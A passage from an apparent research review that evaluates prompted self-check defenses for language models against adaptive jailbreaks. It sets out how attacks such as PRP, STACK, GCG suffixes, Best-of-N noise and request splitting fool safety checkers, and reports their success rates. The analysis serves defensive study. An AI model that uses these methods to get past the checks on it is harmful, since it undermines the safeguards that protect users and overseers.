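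The following averages cover ten jailbreak methods. GPT-3.5 checked requests to GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 checked requests to GPT-4.

| Model | No defense | Direct prompt | Intent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 60% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 5% | 9% |

The direct prompt barely helped GPT-3.5 but worked best on GPT-4. The choice between two quite different instructions mattered a great deal for GPT-3.5, whereas rephrasing SAGE's instructions made little difference in Ding and colleagues' tests. Some large failures don't show in the averages. DrAttack, which breaks a request into parts and swaps in harmless words, still succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-3.5 with the intent prompt. None of these attacks targeted the checker, so the results belong with the static tests.

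Wang and colleagues then trained their own checkers to reduce cost and avoid sending users' requests to OpenAI. They ran both prompts through GPT-4 on about 39,000 requests from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke bad behavior, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to reproduce GPT-4's responses, producing one checker for each prompt. All their adaptive tests of SelfDefend used these tuned checkers, not the prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

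### Three adaptive tests of SelfDefend

Wang and colleagues first ran three automated attacks against the complete system, so that the attacks could adapt to its refusals. These were PAIR, a more elaborate version called TAP, and LLM-Fuzzer, which randomly mutates jailbreak templates. Across four generators and both tuned checkers, the ASR ranged from 0% to 27% and averaged 17%. The same attacks had averaged 11% when the researchers developed the prompts against the generator alone and then replayed them against SelfDefend. The ASR rose most for PAIR against the direct checker, from 7% to 22% on GPT-3.5 and from 12% to 27% on Mistral-7B. Feedback helped in some cases, but these general-purpose attacks made no use of how SelfDefend works.

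The next test was closer to the joint attack on Vicuna. Wang and colleagues used a single prompt, with one part targeting the generator, Llama 2 7B, and another targeting the tuned checker. They used GCG, the gradient search, to find a separate string for each model. They also tried LLM-Fuzzer and RLbreaker, which trains an agent to choose changes to the prompt. With these two methods, they broke the generator first and then attacked the checker.

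| Attack | Direct checker: generator complied | Direct checker: whole system | Intent checker: generator complied | Intent checker: whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43% | 32% | 47% | 4% |
| RLbreaker | 100% | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 76% | 11% | 76% | 1% |

GCG got past the direct checker in 32 of the 43 cases where the generator complied. The intent checker was much harder to beat, but the attack on it may have been unnecessarily difficult. GCG needs a target output, and Wang and colleagues chose one in which the checker correctly states the user's harmful goal and then says there is no violation. Writing out the harmful goal first probably makes the checker more likely to report a violation. An attacker would more naturally try to make the checker summarize the request as something innocent, after which "No" would follow easily. The paper reports no attack with that kind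 of target.

In their third test, Wang and colleagues attacked only the checkers. These included Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 7B that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text, and LLM Self Defense, the prompted check by Phute and colleagues.

| Checker | GCG | RLbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend, tuned with the direct prompt | 8% | 0% |
| SelfDefend, tuned with the intent prompt | 9% | 0% |
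| Llama Guard | 100% | 74% |
| LLM Self Defense | 99% | 82% |

The contrast is large, but the 8% does not fit the previous test, where GCG got 32% of requests through the whole system and so must have gotten at least 32% past the direct checker. Fooling the checker alone should be easier than fooling it while also breaking the generator. The two experiments placed their strings differently and may have differed in other ways, but the search in the checker-only test most likely stopped well short of the best available attack. The 9% for the intent checker comes from the same kind of search, so it may also be too low.

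Another test used HouYi, a tool that searches for distracting text to add to a request so that a model ignores its original instructions. With HouYi's text added, the direct checker answered "No" to 21% of harmful requests and the intent checker to 17%. GCG got past the direct checker 8% of the time in the checker-only test, even though it uses gradients and HouYi doesn't need them, which is another reason to doubt the 8% figure.

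### What tuning contributed

The gap between the 8–9% and the 99% can't be attributed solely to one checker being tuned and the other prompted, because the systems also differ in their instructions, what they were designed to read, and the output the attacker had to produce. To defeat LLM Self Defense, GCG only had to elicit a short statement that the text was harmless.

GCG defeated Llama Guard every time, even though Meta had trained it specifically for safety classification, starting from the same base model as SelfDefend's checkers. Training a checker is evidently not enough to make it robust. Wang and colleagues argue that their checkers are harder to fool because they identify the harmful part or intention before reaching a verdict, whereas Llama Guard gives its verdict first and explains it afterwards. If that is right, some of the benefit comes from the instructions and could carry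 over to a prompted check. Attacking an untuned Llama 2 7B that uses SelfDefend's prompts would test this, but the paper does not include that experiment.

The static results are more informative about what tuning achieved. When the tuned checkers protected GPT-4, the average ASR across the ten jailbreak methods was 11% with the direct version and 9% with the intent version. When GPT-4 was prompted to act as its own checker, the rates were 5% and 9%. Tuning therefore gave a small, cheap model much of GPT-4's ability to recognize jailbreaks. It remains unknown whether tuning also made the checker harder to attack than prompted GPT-4.

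LLM Self Defense, the only prompted checker that Wang and colleagues attacked directly, did not hold up. Its 99% is the paper's most relevant number for self-checks in the strict sense.

### Knowledge without retries, and retries without knowledge

Two studies from 2026 test newer designs. In one, the attacker knows how the defense is built but gets a single attempt. In the other, the attacker gets ten attempts but receives no description of the defense.

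Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Intent and Harm*, divide the check among three prompted copies of Gemini 3 Flash. One looks for harmful intent in the request, another looks for harm in the answer, and the two exchange assessments. The third, an arbiter, then allows or blocks the answer. The researchers compared this setup with a single Gemini checker that reasons step by step before deciding.

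Their attacker knew these roles but not the exact instructions, and used GPT-5 Mini to rewrite each harmful request so that it appeared to serve education, research or defense. The researchers produced 8,413 rewrites this way and used another model to confirm that the harmful goal remained. In a second version, the rewrites also contained justifications meant to sway the arbiter.

| Checker | Original requests | Rewritten requests | Rewrites aimed at the final decision |
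|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompted checker | 12.8% | 21.9% | 24.1% |
| Three-part checker | 4.1% | 7.3% | 8.9% |

Thota and colleagues say that the three-part design degrades more gracefully. Its rate rose by fewer percentage points, but the first kind of rewriting raised both rates by a similar factor, 1.7 for the single checker and 1.8 for the three-part design. The three-part design started out better and stayed better. It also blocked fewer harmless but sensitive requests, 6% compared with 12% for the single checker.

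This attack was mild because GPT-5 Mini wrote each prompt without seeing how the defense responded, and the researchers discarded or regenerated rewrites only if they failed the validity check. A person who knew about the three roles would presumably read the refusal and try a different excuse.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defense that includes a self-check against an adaptive attacker. The defense wraps the user's message in markers, tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, and adds a safety reminder. After the model answers, the same model reads the answer in a fresh context and decides whether it is harmful. The attacker is another language model, Mistral-7B, which works like PAIR and has up to ten attempts per request. After each attempt, it sees the reply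 and the judge's verdict. The self-check runs inside this loop, so the attacker sees only the replies the system would release.

The researchers used 300 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection. They excluded AdvBench because the undefended models refused over 99% of its plain requests. Spotlighting, one of the methods they compared, uses the markers without the reminder or the self-check.

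| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered, with self-check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defense had the lowest attack success rate throughout, but on Qwen an attacker with ten attempts succeeded on almost half of the requests. On Llama, its advantage over Self-Reminder was small enough to be due to chance. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that the defense depends on how well the model it runs on can recognize its own harmful answers.

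They also estimated the self-check's contribution by scoring the answers it suppressed. In the static test on Qwen, the markers and reminder alone would have left an ASR of 18.3%, and the self-check roughly halved that to 9.7%. They do not report the same calculation for the ten-attempt test. The closest available baseline for that test is Spotlighting, and the layered defense's ASR was only about a fifth lower (45.0% versus 56.7%).

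Most of the increase came from extra attempts rather than from what the attacker learned from the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to the defended Qwen, the static attack succeeded on 11. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed. This suggests that an attacker can often get past a self-check without understanding it.

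Some of the increase could be an artifact of the scoring. The loop stops as soon as the judge reports a success, so errors in the attacker's favor accumulate. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of failed attempts as successes, about 10% of requests would appear broken after ten attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰), even if no attack had worked. Bayoumi and colleagues used the same judge for every defense, which keeps the comparison between defenses reasonably fair, but ten attempts still allow more false successes than one.

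### When the defender is also the attacker

Designers are well placed to attack their own defense because they know what the checker reads, have the exact prompt and can run the system as often as they like. Brown and colleagues devised the copying attack because they knew that an ordinary suffix could not reach a checker that reads only the answer. Bayoumi and colleagues found a serious flaw in their first design, which applied its protections only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier missed 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the team removed the classifier.

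Designers have little incentive to keep attacking their own defenses until they break. A paper that proposes a defense is easier to publish if the defense works, and an attack that fails after a reasonable effort looks like evidence that it does. Nothing in these papers suggests bad faith, but a low attack success rate can result from either a weak attack or a strong defense, and only further work can show which.

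In the tests on Vicuna, the result depended heavily on which adaptive attack was used. When the checker read both the request and the answer, the alternating suffix got 2% of requests through, while the split suffix got 49% through. If Brown and colleagues had tested only the alternating suffix, they could have reported that their defense withstood an adaptive attack.

If a defense's own designers get 67% of harmful requests past it, the weakness is real, allowing for errors by the judge, and a more motivated attacker could do at least as well. The low attack success rates for SelfDefend's intent checker and the three-part Gemini check are less certain, because each is based on only a few attacks that could clearly be improved.

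Such attacks take little computing time, at least on small models, so defenders have little reason to leave them untried on that account. Brown and colleagues needed about four hours on one data-center processor to tune a suffix. Bayoumi and colleagues spent about four minutes per request on a consumer graphics card, with the judge running on a laptop. Later researchers cannot simply replay someone else's successful attacks, because only 7% of the prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen also worked when replayed once on Llama behind the same defense.

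## Independent attacks on the checking step

Unlike a self-check's designers, outsiders who attack it have an incentive to show that it fails. They tend to search harder for weaknesses, but they may also choose settings and scoring rules that favor the attack. Their results are therefore better evidence that a self-check can fail than of how often it would fail in use.

### PRP

PRP, the two-step attack by Mangaokar and colleagues on checkers that read only the answer, was the first full attack of this kind. It depends on two conditions. As before, *f*(*p*) is the generator's answer to a prompt *p*. Let *c*(*r*) be the checker's verdict on a text *r* (0 if harmless), and let a dot mean that one text follows another.

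The first condition is that some string Δ makes the checker pass any answer that follows it:

c(Δ · r) = 0 for every answer r.

The second is that some text *q*, placed before a prompt, makes the generator write Δ and then answer as it otherwise would:

f(q · p) = Δ · f(p) for every prompt p.

If both conditions hold, the attacker puts *q* in front of a prompt *p* that already jailbreaks the generator. The verdict is then c(f(q · p)) = c(Δ · f(p)) = 0, and the system releases the harmful answer.

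Whoever controls the prompt has some control over the answer, and so over what the checker reads, as in the copying attack on Vicuna's checker.

In practice, both conditions hold only approximately. Mangaokar and colleagues searched for a Δ that worked on 20 sample answers and hoped it would work on others. Longer strings fooled the checker more often, but the generator copied them less reliably. The best length was about 15 to 20 tokens.

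The researchers gave most of their checkers the prompt from LLM Self Defense. They started from two existing jailbreaks, GCG and PAP. They tuned GCG's suffixes on smaller open models and tried them on 100 AdvBench requests. PAP uses a language model to rewrite a request more persuasively. The table shows the ASR before and after they added PRP.

| Jailbreak | Generator | Checker | No checker | Checker, original jailbreak | Checker, with PRP |
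|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna-33B | Llama 2 70B | 90% | 16% | 55–59% |
| GCG | Vicuna-33B | Vicuna-33B | 90% | 14% | 61–73% |
| GCG | Guanaco-13B | Llama 2 70B | 88% | 21% | 73–95% |
| GCG | Guanaco-13B | Vicuna-33B | 88% | 14% | 83–91% |
| PAP | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 0% | 80% |
| PAP | Vicuna-33B | GPT-3.5 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The ranges cover two versions of the search, one using gradients from the checker and the other using only its output probabilities. Neither was consistently better. When GPT-3.5 was the checker, the researchers tuned Δ on four small open models and did not query GPT-3.5 during the search. GPT-3.5 had blocked every PAP prompt that succeeded on Llama 2, but with PRP 80% got through. This is more than the 66% that succeeded with no checker, perhaps because the text PRP adds also makes the generator more willing to answer.

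Mangaokar and colleagues state that PRP always restores at least the success rate that the original jailbreak had without a checker. Their figures for Vicuna-33B contradict this. With GCG, the Vicuna checker lowered the success rate by 76 percentage points, and the stronger version of PRP recovered all but 17 of those points. The Llama 2 checker lowered it by 74 points, and PRP recovered all but 31. PRP also needs a jailbreak that works on the generator. GCG never succeeded on Llama 2 70B, and adding PRP raised its success rate only to 1% or 2%.

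The researchers tested the checkers more directly by using generators with little or no safety training. Mistral-7B answered 99% of the harmful requests without any jailbreak. The Llama 2 checker let 8% through and the Vicuna checker 12%. With PRP, both figures rose to between 89% and 98%, so the checkers provided almost no protection.

The main reason for caution is that Mangaokar and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. If PRP's extra text made the generator ramble or answer vaguely, the checker would correctly pass the answer, but the researchers would still record a successful attack. This could inflate the figures, though probably not enough to explain a rise from 8% to 89%.

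### STACK

PRP's prompts look odd, so a second checker that reads the request might stop them. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked a system with both kinds of checker in *STACK*, an AAAI paper. Qwen3-14B wrote the answers, and two copies of Gemma 2 9B were prompted with a few worked examples so that one scored the request and the other scored the answer. The prompted Gemma model blocked attacks better than ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that Google trained from the same base model.

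The test conditions favored the defense. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests, which they describe as too many for most uses. Their main dataset, ClearHarm, contains only requests with no plausible innocent purpose. They also counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the highest harm rating, and they removed any text aimed at the checker before the judge read the answer.

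In the static test, PAP rewrote each request 40 times and never got an answer past both checkers. The adaptive attack, STACK, also used 40 rewrites per request but added one string tuned to the request checker and another tuned to the answer checker. As in PRP, the generator had to repeat the second string in its answer. STACK succeeded on 71% of requests. Since the number of rewrites was the same, the rise from 0% to 71% came from targeting the checkers.

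The attacker needed to know which component had blocked each attempt, but did not need any model's weights or probabilities. This information lets the attacker defeat the components one at a time. Without it, the attacker cannot tell whether a string meant to fool the answer checker failed or the request checker blocked the prompt first.

Preparing the attack required a search that took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor. If every run used its full number of steps, the search also needed more than 800,000 queries, which a provider might notice. The 71% figure is for the best of four finished attacks, although a real attacker would also keep the best one.

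In a less demanding version of the attack, the attacker had full access to a copy of the system, built from Qwen3 checkers with a much simpler prompt. The attacker searched for strings that worked on this copy, then sent the finished attack to the Gemma system. It succeeded on 33% of requests after 15 hours of computing and 40 queries per request. McKenzie and colleagues used the real checkers to choose which strings to send, so an attacker without separate access to them would need more queries or might do worse.

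STACK also confirms that attacking two targets at once involves a tradeoff. Against the generator alone, its attack did worse than plain PAP because the added strings made the answers less helpful or less relevant. The checkers therefore still provided some protection.

### How easily a verdict changes

PRP and STACK both rely on automated search. Studies of models that grade answers suggest that simpler text can also change a verdict.

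Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, used their RobustJudge test suite to try 15 attacks on models that rate answer quality. In one experiment, each model compared a correct translation with a deliberately poor one that contained text meant to make the model choose it. The table shows how often the model failed to choose the correct translation under an attack that makes the grading task look already finished. The first three rows are widely used grading prompts.

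| Grading prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | OpenChat-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 7% | 38% | 5% | 13% |
| Arena-Hard | 0% | 96% | 39% | 3% |
| Google Vertex | 73% | 49% | 28% | 7% |
| Optimized by the researchers | 2% | 14% | 3% | 14% |

The Arena-Hard prompt was the best of the four for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so a prompt that works well on one model may be a poor choice for another. The optimized prompt did well on most models, even though Li and colleagues had tuned it on only one model and one language pair. These figures include mistakes the models might have made without any attack. The study also did not test attackers who knew what defenses were in place.

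Li and colleagues also tried placing another prompted model in front of the grader to screen out manipulated answers. This screen reduced the attack success rate from about 60% to 27%, but it accepted only 67% of harmless inputs.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested safety verdicts directly, rather than judgments of translation quality. They took 300 harmful answers, added a fixed, readable sentence or two before or after each one, and left the rest unchanged. They then counted how many correct "unsafe" verdicts became "safe".

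Most combinations of model and added text had little effect, but a few had a large one. A brief refusal placed before the harmful answer changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A claim that the material was for a university course changed 12.3% of the verdicts of Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that companies use as a filter. No added text changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which was within its normal variation. A majority vote of three verdicts reduced GPT-4o-mini's failures only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so the errors were mostly consistent.

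Prompt wording mattered here too. The GPT-4o-mini prompt that produced the 19.9% failure rate already included a warning about refusals followed by harmful details. A shorter prompt with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content cut the rate to 1.7%. A developer could make the same change to a self-check just by editing its prompt, but Zhou and colleagues did not design new text to defeat the shorter prompt.

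Even added text that isn't deceptive can cause judging errors. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that safety judges missed more harmful answers after another model rewrote them as stories, though the rewriting barely changed human verdicts.

All three studies test only PRP's first condition, that some text changes the verdict. To use such text against a deployed self-check, an attacker would still have to get the generator to produce it together with a harmful answer.

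A checker trained on known attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) trained a small safety model against one family of attacks and cut their success rate from 75% to under 2%, but an adaptive search still beat the model on 47 of 50 harmful requests.

### Requests split into harmless parts

In all these attacks, the checker gives a wrong verdict. An attacker can also succeed when every verdict is right. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a harmful text *w* can usually be built from parts *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ according to some structure *S*:

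w = S(e₁, …, eₙ).

A checker may block a text but permit each of its parts. An attacker can then ask for the parts in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, so the checker never evaluates the whole text. For example, someone who wants to cut down a stop sign could ask which saws cut steel tubing and, in another conversation, how road crews anchor signposts. Refusing those questions would also mean refusing builders and students who ask them.

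The argument applies to any check that examines one text at a time, however accurate, and to a model's own trained refusals. But it does not show that every harmful task is easy to split. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs to know which parts to ask for and how to put them together.

The same paper proves a separate result about checkers that read only the answer. It assumes that an answer is forbidden if the user can decode it into something forbidden. A user who knows a reversible code can ask the model to encode a forbidden answer so that it looks like a permitted one. A checker that doesn't know which codes the user knows can therefore never be sure that an answer is acceptable, so it must forbid everything or permit everything.

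This worst-case result assumes that the model can apply any code accurately. It does not cover checkers that also read the request, where they might see the encoding instructions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about filters on both prompts and answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these filters cannot detect some harmful inputs and outputs with any practical amount of computing. Neither result predicts how often a filter will fail against ordinary attackers.

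Experiments show that splitting works in practice. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), one model broke hazardous biology and chemistry questions into smaller ones, put those to a second model behind safety filters, and combined the answers. Splitting gave the attacking model more information about the correct answers than the PAIR jailbreak did, and triggered fewer alarms. On the biology questions, with Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting triggered 0.34 alarms per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR.

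*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The attacker used a weak model without safeguards to split each question into smaller ones and combine the answers. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 19%, and splitting raised it to between 45% and 51%. Guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so these figures overstate what the attacker learned. On models that refused less often, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary jailbreaks did about as well as splitting. Splitting therefore seems most useful against models that refuse most often.

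### Using a different model as the checker

One response to attacks like PRP is to choose a checker from a different model family than the generator, so that text that fools the generator is less likely to fool the checker too. The evidence that this helps is mixed. When Vicuna-33B wrote the answers, PRP's gradient version succeeded 61% of the time against a Vicuna checker and 59% against a Llama 2 checker. The gap was wider with the other version of the search, which succeeded 73% of the time against the Vicuna checker and 55% against the Llama 2 checker.

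It may matter more whether the attacker can practice on a similar checker. STACK's success rate fell from 71% to 33% when the attacker had to prepare on Qwen3 checkers and then attack Gemma ones. McKenzie and colleagues recommend building checkers from unreleased models or private training data and not offering similar models to the public. This precaution can fail, since PRP's strings, tuned on small open models, worked very well against GPT-3.5.

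There is also an argument for keeping the check inside the generator. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) proposes LADE, a detector that uses the probabilities the generator assigns to its first output token. An attacker has to change those probabilities while still getting the same model to answer, and the two goals conflict. A separate checker can be fooled more independently of the generator. In a test where attackers had full access to the models and the same search budget against each detector, LADE caught 24 of 50 harmful prompts. A safety classifier called WildGuard caught 11, and the others each caught at most one.

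LADE is not a prompted check, and this result comes from a single attack that its own designers ran. Still, the result suggests that the better choice depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with the weights of both models can attack a separate checker too, while one without them may have trouble finding a good substitute to develop the attack on.

### Giving the attacker less feedback

STACK's strongest version works only if the attacker can tell which component blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's interface disclosed this and that they could infer it for GPT-5. They found weaknesses in both systems by attacking the components separately. They recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the generator write them. Response times can also reveal where a request was blocked, so they suggest running every stage even after an early one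 flags the request.

These measures are easy to implement, but attackers can still see when an attack succeeds, and hiding the replies made only a modest difference in the ten-attempt test by Bayoumi and colleagues. Someone who prepares an attack on a copy needs even less feedback. Hiding which component refused probably makes a long search much harder, but it helps less against someone who tries many different prompts or starts with a finished attack.

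### Checking more than one text

A checker can also read the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic moved to this design. Its earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers scattered a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or had the model replace dangerous terms with harmless ones. The answers made sense only alongside the prompt, which the answer classifier did not receive.

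The researchers invited people to attack both designs. They counted an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. People found 13 serious attacks on the old design in 695,000 queries and two on the new one in 226,000. The new design's rate is about half the old one's, but with so few attacks the difference could easily be due to chance. Attacks that got answers to all eight questions also took longer to find on the new design. The only one took 100 hours, while the four on the old design took an average of 27 hours.

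These were trained classifiers, so the figures do not carry over to a prompted self-check. The reason for the improvement might carry over, because a prompted checker that reads only the answer also has to judge it without the request. However, McKenzie and colleagues deliberately withheld the request from their answer checker, so that a string that fooled the first checker would not automatically fool the second.

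Even a checker that reads a whole conversation has to decide when to step in. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) discusses a task in which an AI agent completes a harmful goal over about 70 messages. An alarm at the first message would disrupt much legitimate work, while one at message 71 would be too late to prevent the harm.

None of this catches a request split across separate conversations. Catching one requires a record of what each user has asked, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a defense that keeps one. They scored detection so that random guessing gets 0.5 and ranking every harmful case above every harmless one gets 1. Llama Guard 3, reading one prompt at a time, scored 0.60 on split requests. They then trained a version of Llama Guard 3 to rate each prompt, kept each user's most suspicious prompts, and gave them to a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to read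 together. This raised the larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86.

The gain shrinks if the attacker knows about the record. An attacker can hide suspicious questions among many harmless ones, which made all the detectors in the study raise far more false alarms. An attacker can also switch accounts, so that the provider sees several short histories that each look innocent.

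## Controlled experiments with repeated attempts

PRP and STACK depend on finding text that fools a particular checker. An attacker can also send a harmful request over and over, with or without small changes, until one attempt succeeds.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues turned this into a standard attack. Their program randomly changes a request's capitalization, scrambles some of its words and alters a few characters before sending it. It repeats this with fresh changes until a judge reports a harmful answer or the attempts run out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when asked once in plain text. The share rose to 41% with 100 altered copies of each request and to 78% with 10,000.

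Altering the prompt helps attackers much more than resending it. With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as unaltered ones on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Best-of-N also works at temperature zero, because the changes to the prompt are themselves random. Its success rate over 10,000 attempts was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower at temperature zero than at temperature 1, depending on the model. The attack also combines well with other jailbreaks. When Hughes and colleagues put a long series of examples of compliance before each request, they needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to succeed on 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

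They did not try the attack on a prompted self-check, but Zhang and colleagues did in 2026, in the most detailed controlled study of the question so far. Zhang's team made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests, for a total of 10,000 attempts per combination of model, defense and attack. The generators were four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer carried out the harmful task.

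The two main attacks were CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming exercise, and the character noise from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Character noise produces 100 different prompts per request. CodeAttack uses the same prompt for every attempt at a request, so attempts differ only because of the model's random sampling.

The study covers three self-checks: SAGE, which combines the check with the answer; LLM Self Defense, in which the same model reads its finished draft; and SelfDefend, in which a separate model reads the request. Zhang and colleagues compare these with trained classifiers that screen requests and with SemanticSmooth, a defense that paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote. They ran the experiments in several rounds and corrected a mistake in the code encoding along the way. The correction lowered coverage in one condition from 67% to about 60%. The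 same condition can therefore have different figures in different tables below, and comparisons are reliable only within a table.

### From single attempts to coverage

Coverage is the share of requests that an attacker breaks at least once within *N* attempts. Suppose the researchers made *M* attempts at a request and *k* of them succeeded. If an attacker had made only *N* of those attempts, chosen at random, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaging over all *B* requests gives the coverage:

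coverage(N) = (1/B) Σ [1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)]

For example, a request that succeeded in 4 of 100 attempts has a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 10. When *N* equals *M*, the fraction is zero for any request with at least one success, so coverage is the share of requests broken at least once.

Coverage can be far higher than the success rate per attempt. With SAGE protecting Gemma, only 0.22% of the encoded attempts succeeded, or 22 in 10,000. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the chance of breaking any one of them in 100 attempts would be

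1 − (1 − 0.0022)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 20%.

The measured coverage was 15%, although only one of the 15 broken requests produced an answer with usable harmful detail.

For a given average success rate, the equal-vulnerability figure is an upper limit on expected coverage, because successes tend to concentrate on the easier requests and repeated successes on the same request add nothing to coverage. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula to show how a 1% success rate per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, but caution that the formula may not describe requests that differ in difficulty. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, uses a mathematical model that gives each request its own baseline resistance and sensitivity to changes in the prompt. As attempts accumulate, the easier requests are broken first, so the number remaining depends increasingly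 on the hardest ones. Biroli fitted the model to data from five open models without a self-check, and it predicted success over 10,000 altered prompts from data on the first 100.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons show how misleading the rate per attempt can be. In a later round on Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts, and Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier that screened the requests, stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker eventually broke 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under Llama Guard 3, a difference too small to rank the two defenses. On Llama-3.1-8B, SemanticSmooth reduced the success rate of encoded attempts from 50% to 33%, but coverage over 100 attempts fell only from 95% to 93%.

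### The attack on SAGE

The table gives the main result against SAGE. An answer counts as usefully harmful if it names specific materials or quantities, or gives a concrete procedure for the task.

| Model | Noisy requests, 100 attempts | Encoded request, one attempt | Encoded request, 100 attempts | Usefully harmful, 100 encoded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 4.7% | 67% | 24% |
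| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 1.8% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 0.2% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 3.2% | 22% | 6% |

Against SAGE, character noise barely worked even with 100 attempts, and a single encoded attempt succeeded less than 5% of the time on every model. Sending the encoded request 100 times worked much better. SAGE still provided some protection, since the same attack succeeded on 92% to 97% of requests to the undefended models.

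Zhang and colleagues describe the combined attack as 9 to 68 times as effective as the sum of its parts on the three smaller models. That comparison makes the result sound more surprising than it is, because one part gets 100 attempts and the other only one, and any attack that sometimes works will break more requests when repeated. If all requests were equally vulnerable, an attack with the 4.7% success rate seen on Llama-3.1-8B would break 99% of them in 100 attempts. The same calculation gives 83% for Qwen and 96% for the 70B model, but measured coverage was 22% on both. SAGE's failures were heavily concentrated in certain requests, so repetition achieved less than the average rates would suggest.

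Under SAGE, some requests were reliably vulnerable, but most were not broken in 100 attempts. Among the broken requests, the median number of successes in 100 attempts was 8 on the 70B model and 5 on Qwen. Coverage was the same on both models, but the attacker would usually need fewer attempts on the 70B model.

On Llama-3.1-8B, only 12% of the successful answers were usefully harmful under the stricter count, or about 57 in 10,000 attempts. Another 53% were empty scaffolding, such as placeholders or a restatement of the task. The proportion of empty answers was similar without SAGE, so the encoding itself seems to produce many of them. A code exercise gives the model a template, which it can fill in without providing much information.

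The 95% intervals for the usefully harmful counts run from 13 to 28 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 3 to 13 on Qwen and 0 to 3 on Gemma. These counts give clear evidence that the combination beats its parts on Llama-3.1-8B, inconclusive evidence on Qwen and none on Gemma. Ordinary coverage on Gemma is also unstable. It fell from 15% to 8% when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different random seed, because the few successes can easily be spread over a different number of requests. On the other three models, coverage changed by at most two percentage points.

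These results are consistent with the 99% defense success rate in Ding and colleagues' paper, which included CodeAttack but ran it at temperature zero and without best-of-N repetition. Zhang and colleagues' single encoded attempts also rarely succeeded, but their experiment gave the attacker more attempts and more randomness. Coverage on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 28% with ten and 67% with 100, and was still rising at that point. The researchers tried to extrapolate further, but their statistical model predicted only 55% at 100 attempts, so they drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts.

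### Encoding and variation

Unlike character noise, the combined attack disguises the request as code and repeats one prompt instead of sending many different ones. Zhang and colleagues separated these two factors on Llama-3.1-8B with a 2 × 2 experiment that crossed plain or encoded requests with fixed or varied prompts. To vary the encoded prompts, they had another model paraphrase the request before encoding it. The attacker had 100 attempts in every condition.

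The table shows how many of the 100 requests the attacker broke. Its first, third, fourth and fifth rows form the 2 × 2 experiment, and character noise is included for comparison.

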